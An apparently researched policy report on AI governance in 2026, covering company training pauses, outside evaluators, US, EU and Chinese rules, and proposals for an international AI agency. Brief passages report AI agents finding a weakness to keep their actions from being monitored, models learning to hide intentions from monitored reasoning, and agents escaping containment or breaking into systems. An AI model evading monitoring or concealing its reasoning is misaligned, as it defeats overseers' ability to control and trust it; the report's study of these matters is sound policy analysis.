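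Outside evaluators can see more than investors can. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can remove confidential details, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the confidential information would help malicious users or competitors.

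This arrangement soon showed its limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as governments trust IAEA inspectors who cannot publish everything they see. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a government cannot choose which agency inspects it.

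METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

### The biologists' conditions

The biologists' pause was short, and it held in a small field with little commercial competition. Few companies work at the frontier of AI, but they depend on one another much less than the biologists did. In 1974 a laboratory often had to ask a signatory of the Berg letter for plasmids, whereas a competitor of Anthropic can start a training run without Anthropic's help.

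Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a halt as long as the biologists' seven months could use up all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right, the companies' halts are far too short. They are short partly because each company stopped alone.

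The largest difference from the biological precedents is money. The biologists paused before Genentech existed, while Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic joined the stock market. OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, and 刘 reports that this disappointed some investors. Safety measures also use equipment that could otherwise earn money. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored.

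The companies made these halts despite commercial pressure, which probably influenced what they stopped. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers saw little interruption. The biologists had also let most of their research continue, which helped to win support. But they named the forbidden experiments in advance and asked everyone to avoid them, whereas each AI company chose which of its own activities to suspend.

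The NIH was able to make the Asilomar recommendations conditions of its grants, although it did so only after the pause. AI companies have no common funder that could enforce their promises in this way. Shareholders, lenders and customers pay for frontier models, and they have different interests.

OpenAI could partly test this hazard by asking its agents to attack their own enclosure and seeing whether they got out, just as virologists fed modified bacteria to mice. But a model may behave differently when it is being watched. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model that knows about the monitoring can learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. A bacterium that fails to infect a mouse has not concealed an ability to do so, which is why passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than it was for *E. coli* K12.

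### Do developers want outside rules?

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, tech employees began signing a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 had signed by mid-August. This is good evidence that many people in the industry want outside rules, but weaker evidence that their employers do. Cohen and Boyer could keep the promise they signed in 1974 by changing their own experiments, whereas most employees of an AI company cannot stop a training run.

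The companies' clearest joint commitment came on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

- controls during training and use, including ones that stop models from breaking into computer systems;
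- an internal team to check that the controls work and correct any problems;
- an outside auditor to check independently;
- a committee of independent board members to review the audits and make sure the company acts on them.

These layers resemble the university biosafety committees under the NIH Guidelines, but the government has not tied funding or penalties to them. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then too.

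The companies gave up little by signing the Accord, so it is weak evidence of what they want. Signing may also have helped them avoid a law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the Accord legal force.

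Amodei asks for more. He wants a five-part law covering risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In 1977, by contrast, university biologists wanted a federal law partly because it would override stricter local rules.

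Amodei proposes a legal requirement that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a more capable one, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The gap is consistent with a sincere wish to slow down without losing ground, but also with a hope that the rule would hurt rivals more. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

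OpenAI makes a similar case in *People must remain in control of the future*, posted the same day. It says its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it could not tell whether other laboratories had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards. Both companies appear to want a rule that binds their competitors, but Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

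### What triggers each law

The EU has gone furthest in turning such promises into law. Its AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as scoring people for their social behaviour, and treats others, such as sorting job applications, as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must assess the systems' risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The amendments also ban AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026.

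Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If training exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can extend these extra duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

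The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, and in October he set up a task force to report on AI within 120 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that states have led so far, but that power in Washington is about to shift and demands for new restrictions are growing.

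California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

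China mainly regulates services offered to the public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The service's output must respect "core socialist values". The measures exempt research and products that the public in mainland China cannot use. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Rules for services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026.

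| Rule | Main trigger | Official clearance before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Usually not; most developers assess themselves |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Compute, or capability if the Commission decides | No, but developers must notify the Commission |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Compute and company revenue | No |
| US federal scheme of June 2026 | A company's agreement to take part | Voluntary examination |
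| China's 2023 measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Yes |

Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 3×10^25 operations. In Europe it must assess large-scale risks, but it falls below California's thresholds for both revenue and computation. If it uses the model only for its own research, China's rules on services offered to the public do not apply.

European and American AI laws differ mainly in how many uses they cover and how large their fines are. They do not divide over whether to regulate the product or the process, as the rules on modified crops do. Europe, California and New York all use a compute threshold, which depends on how a developer made the model. China's requirement to register before launch is the closest of these rules to Europe's approval system for crops, although it deals largely with political content.

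OpenAI now proposes relying solely on a standard measurement of capability, which none of these laws does. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company would combine other tests with perplexity, which scores a model on how well it predicts each successive piece of a text. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better.

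Companies divide text into pieces differently, which makes their models' perplexity scores hard to compare. If a model gives each piece of a passage a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If another model gives the passage the same overall probability but divides it into twice as many pieces, each piece has a probability of one in two, because ½ × ½ = ¼, and the perplexity is 2. The second score looks much better, although both models predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by calculating the score per character, but they would still have to agree on a test text that no model had seen. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published.

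### One model for every market

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that companies often follow European rules worldwide when making a separate version for Europe would cost too much. For AI, this depends on what the rule covers. A company would rather not train and test a frontier model twice, so safety procedures can spread to every market. But it can cheaply switch off a feature in one country, so rules about features are less likely to spread.

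The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, shows how rules can spread beyond the place that wrote them. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The next month OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the code as meeting the state's own requirements, evidently because it preferred to follow one set of procedures in both places. But American developers had already published safety policies before the code existed, so European law is not the only reason for their safety practices.

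Companies have withheld products as well. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in Europe and blamed EU competition law. Meta said that year that it would not give the EU its models that handle both images and text because the rules were unpredictable. Its dispute with regulators was mainly about using Europeans' posts as training data.

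All these cases involved privacy or competition law, so they do not show that the AI Act itself keeps products out of the EU, but companies can clearly serve each market differently. For example, OpenAI blocked Italian users in March 2023 after an order from Italy's privacy regulator, and let them back in about four weeks later with an age check. A grain exporter would have needed separate silos and ships to treat markets differently.

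### Why a border check fails

When Chinese officials rejected American maize in 2013, they could test a ship's cargo in port for the DNA of the unapproved variety. Model weights can be downloaded instead of shipped, and the connection may be encrypted. A terabyte file takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit a second. Often the weights do not cross the border at all, because a user in Paris can send questions to a computer in Virginia.

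Even if customs officials had the file, they could not tell whether it was legal. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of training text

The file shows how many weights a model has but not how much text the developer trained it on. A model with 400 billion weights takes about 7×10^24 operations to train on 3 trillion pieces of text, which is below the European threshold. Training it on 15 trillion pieces takes about 3.6×10^25, well above the threshold. The two files would be the same size, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records, as European inspectors may have to for some gene-edited plants.

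Officials could search for a banned model by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, but this would find only exact copies. If someone changes a single weight slightly, the fingerprint is completely different but the model works as before. Comparing the weights or the model's answers might still identify an altered copy, but officials would need to find that copy first.

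Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that handle images. A large European company had good reason to obey because Meta could sue it, but someone who downloaded a copy from another user and ran it at home had little to fear.

Governments can still act against businesses. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already released the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft was offering R1 through its cloud service. The next month the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. China's rules on political content applied to DeepSeek's service at home but did not stop a foreign company from removing the censorship from a copy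 of the model.

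## Proposals for an international AI agency and the objections to them

National AI laws cannot stop files from crossing borders, so some scientists and heads of government want an international body, but they disagree about what it should do. Some want it to inspect companies. Others want it to check national regulators, control who can buy chips, or only study the science.

### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

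In 2023, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders proposed an authority that would inspect developers directly. They did not specify which countries would have to join, or what would happen to a country that kept the inspectors out.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an agency that would certify countries. The agency would set minimum standards, and each government would write them into law and supervise its own developers. The agency would audit that supervision. Members would refuse to import products made using an uncertified country's AI, and could refuse to sell chips to that country. A developer there would lose foreign customers, which would give it a reason to ask its government for regulation.

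A group of AI scientists called for a similar body the following year. According to Fortune (2024), it would make sure states adopted a few basic measures, including a register of models and "tripwires", which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can refuse new routes to airlines from a country whose oversight falls short. Governments find these audits easier to accept than foreign inspectors in their companies' offices, but everyone then depends on the national regulators. In 2017 American officials approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees, and many other countries relied on that approval. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months, killing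 346 people.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car part whether engineers designed it with an uncertified model. Like the European rules on genetically modified crops, the ban would depend on how a company made the product, so exporting countries might well challenge it at the World Trade Organization.

### Chips as reward and penalty

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency and a treaty on chips. Governments would require companies to accept oversight before assembling large numbers of advanced chips, and this oversight might include a risk assessment before each big training run. The agency would check each government's rules. Only countries that joined the treaty and passed the check could import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join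 and comply.

The agency would promote research, share benefits and monitor compliance, combining promotion and oversight as the IAEA does. Belfield would build it in stages from the existing network of national AI testing institutes, starting with joint tests of models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. The treaty would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip an identity number, then add random audits and, later, security features in the chips themselves. He also describes a way to check data centres without reading anyone's data. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each chip is in use. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

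Belfield argues that chips suit such a treaty better than nuclear equipment does. By his count, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

A ban on chip sales would take longer to have an effect than a ban on reactor fuel, because most power reactors need new fuel every year or two, whereas a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has. The penalty would also mainly affect countries that import chips. American companies design most of the best chips, so other members could not easily use such a ban to punish the United States.

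Countries that cannot buy chips may also learn to make them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led forum, claims that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, which have an interest in ending the controls. Still, if a treaty began as an extension of American export controls, China would see it as a continuation of them. Belfield himself makes agreements with adversaries the last stage of another proposal, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

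Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name and much of its logic from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Hatz summarises its three commitments: members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together limit non-members' access to essential inputs such as chips. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to lead.

The risks to suppliers and recipients would depend on whether members shared chips or online access to models. Supplying chips is risky because the recipient can train its own models and keep the chips if it later breaks its promises. Online access offers many of the same benefits, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier, who can cut it off at any time.

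Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, revive for AI the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control over the technology itself. This would require AI companies to give up their most valuable business.

### Bodies that study and record

The United Nations chose the least powerful design. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel that reviews existing research on AI but cannot demand data from companies or tell governments what to do. Even so, the United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that the panel's preliminary findings in July 2026 included risks to users' mental health, possible destructive uses, and difficulties in controlling the technology.

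More than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a somewhat stronger body in an open letter on 13 October 2026. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for isolating AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious security incidents. Developers would have to report every escape to the body, and the reports would eventually become public, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The scientists want developers to keep such models off outside networks by default until engineers agree on safer ways to connect them.

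Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, compared the register to air accident investigations, which let the whole industry learn from one crash. According to the news site Arab48, he thinks countries can share incident reports without adopting the same regulations.

| Design | Members | Power | Inducement | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's authority, 2023 | Left open | Inspect developers, limit releases | Greater safety | None named against a country |
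| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Countries that seek certification | Audit national regulators | Access to members' markets | Import bans, perhaps chip bans |
| Belfield, 2024 | Any country that meets the standards | Monitor national rules, later inspect data centres | Advanced chips, shared benefits | Loss of chip imports |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | United States and allies at first | Regulate developers at home | Shared benefits | Loss of chips and other inputs |
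| Scientists' letter, 2026 | Left open | Set standards, register incidents | Lessons from others' failures | None named |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Review research | Shared expertise | None |

### Learning from the differences

Critics of the nuclear model argue that AI is too different for the comparison to help. A nuclear weapon is one kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and inspectors struggle to detect it. Hatz, who reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, accepts most of these differences. She argues that they can be instructive, because it is useful to know why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI.

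She found that researchers also use nuclear history to describe rivalries between states more precisely and to get people to consider proposals that would otherwise seem extreme. These uses do not require AI to closely resemble a bomb. For example, Toby Ord (2022) studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. He concluded that AI developers could not count on keeping their key ideas secret for long, even with security that strict, and should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. His argument is about how people leak secrets, so it would apply to many technologies.

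Another study in the review, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. An agency that paid for safety research without limiting deployment might have the same effect.

Hatz selected only studies that use nuclear history to give advice on AI, and she excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it cannot show whether they would have learned more from aviation or banking. Her argument also gives limited support to people who want to copy the IAEA, because she finds the history useful mainly as a warning, which is a reason to study the agency but only sometimes a reason to build a similar one.

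### Disagreement about the danger

Governments agreed about the danger of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, but they do not agree about the danger of AI. In September 2026 President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", Business Standard reports. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures.

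Supporters of a register can reply that it does not require agreement about extinction. The scientists who signed the letter partly agreed with LeCun, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A government that considers AI an ordinary technology still has reason to want fewer break-ins. The reply is much weaker for an agency that could stop a training run, because its members would have to agree on the danger of a model nobody has built yet.

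### Copies, companies and vetoes

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied, so the stronger designs focus on chips and large training runs, where officials can act before a model is finished. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if developers could do frontier work with far less compute or spread it over many sites. None of these designs offers a remedy for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

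Durbin's objection that private companies build AI is less serious than it sounds, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations in countries such as Japan. The government signs the safeguards agreement and is responsible for every plant on its territory. Trager and colleagues would make governments responsible for AI developers in the same way. Expertise is the harder problem, because AI companies know far more about their models than most officials do. An agency would have to recruit from the industry it was checking and rely on that industry for much of the evidence.

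The IAEA's failures are a more serious objection. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and the UN Security Council did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. An AI agency that reported violations to the Council would have the same problem from the start, because the United States and China lead the field and both can veto the Council's decisions.

Trade penalties avoid this obstacle, because no country can veto another's decision not to sell it chips or buy its products. French President Emmanuel Macron made such a proposal in November 2026, arguing that companies should have to accept agreed safety principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. But trade penalties work only if the large markets take part, and excluding American models would be expensive for a government that depends on them.

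### Diplomats and deadlines

States took almost four years to turn Eisenhower's 1953 speech into a working agency, and AI changes faster than reactors did. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" that no AI developer could cross. They wanted these limits to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Five weeks before that deadline, the UN secretary-general was still asking states to begin discussing something weaker.

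Diplomats can move quickly when their governments give up little power. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report within a year of the General Assembly's decision to create the panel. By contrast, formal talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2017, and negotiators recently extended them until 2028.

Letting a technical body revise a treaty's limits later would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would not speed up the original negotiation. Belfield expects that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to build. He therefore suggests starting with existing testing institutes, so that governments benefit from the early stages even if they never reach the later ones.

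### The United States and China

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan had already criticized burdensome international rules and Chinese influence on them.

The same administration has accepted narrower forms of cooperation. On 25 September it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In October it stopped blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing, CNA reports. The administration seems willing to exchange information with other governments but opposed to any body that could overrule it.

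Hatz cites two studies that suggest how far the US-China talks might go. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt a wider agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would look like and see a benefit in restraint. Jeffrey Ding (2024) examined American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. An incident channel needs much less trust than a joint inspection, since each government chooses what to report.

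Other countries could start without the two powers, as Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, hopes to do. Some of them have more leverage than they have used. ASML is based in the Netherlands, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in its chip-printing machines. The Dutch and German governments have joined Stubb's appeal for oversight, though its signatories did not propose using exports as pressure. American companies also supply parts for ASML's machines, so the United States could retaliate.

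Without an agreement, rivals may rely on threats. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), also covered in Hatz's review, suggest that states could deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. This would require no agency, but each government would need to know what its rival was building. A mistaken attack could start a war, and even a successful one can leave everyone less informed, as when inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium.

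### Countries without frontier models

An agency run by the leading AI countries might make their lead permanent, much as India says the NPT did for the five recognised nuclear powers. Designs that share chips or other benefits partly address this objection. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund of about $3 billion to build AI capacity in poorer countries, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that no donors had been named by late November.

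Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thinks a frontier developer should pay if its AI agent breaks into a bank in her country. She also wants the power to switch off a foreign model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. Small countries could require such a switch in their purchase contracts without waiting for a treaty. The switch would stop the service they had bought, but not an agent attacking from a computer elsewhere.

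Many governments would also struggle to use the warnings an agency sent them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

### What governments have done so far

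By the end of November 2026, governments had created institutions and forums to study, test and discuss AI, but had not created an international body with power over developers.

| Step | Status | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI testing institutes | In operation since 2024 | None of its own |
| UN scientific panel | In operation; preliminary report July 2026 | None |
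| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First meeting July 2026 | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | None |
| Paris Call | Signed November 2026 | Voluntary promises |
| Institution in the Norway-Finland call | Proposed September 2026 | Would depend on negotiations |
| Scientists' standards body and register | Proposed October 2026 | Would require incident reports |
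| UN risk management framework | Proposed November 2026 | None directly; would guide national rules |

The Norwegian and Finnish initiative comes closest to requesting an AI agency. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, 22 leaders asked companies to have their models tested before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

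The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Gill said in November that 32 states had joined. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb also prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The organisers did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, perhaps for a similar reason. They gained signatures by leaving out the questions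 that would determine how much power an agency had.

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November. Altman, Amodei and the American treasury secretary attended. The meeting produced the Paris Call, in which developers promised to disclose known risks, give qualified outside experts access to their models, and build in ways to shut the models down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The signatories also agreed to publish test results in a standard format, except for sensitive details. France's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

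One advantage of the Paris Call over the Norwegian and Finnish text is that the companies signed it too. Two weeks later, by Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. A public collection of comparable test results would be useful to any future agency, whatever its powers.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his G7 counterparts in September about a technology stability board that would evaluate models, Arab48 reports. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference report recommends a system centred on the UN. Having several competing forums gives reluctant governments an excuse to wait and see which one succeeds.

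Guterres made the latest appeal on 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados. He asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The hosts jointly asked states only to begin discussions.

Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries in applying these measures. Gill described it as neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wants national rules that work together, so governments could keep their own laws. That makes the framework easier to accept than an inspectorate, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington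 or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade both governments.
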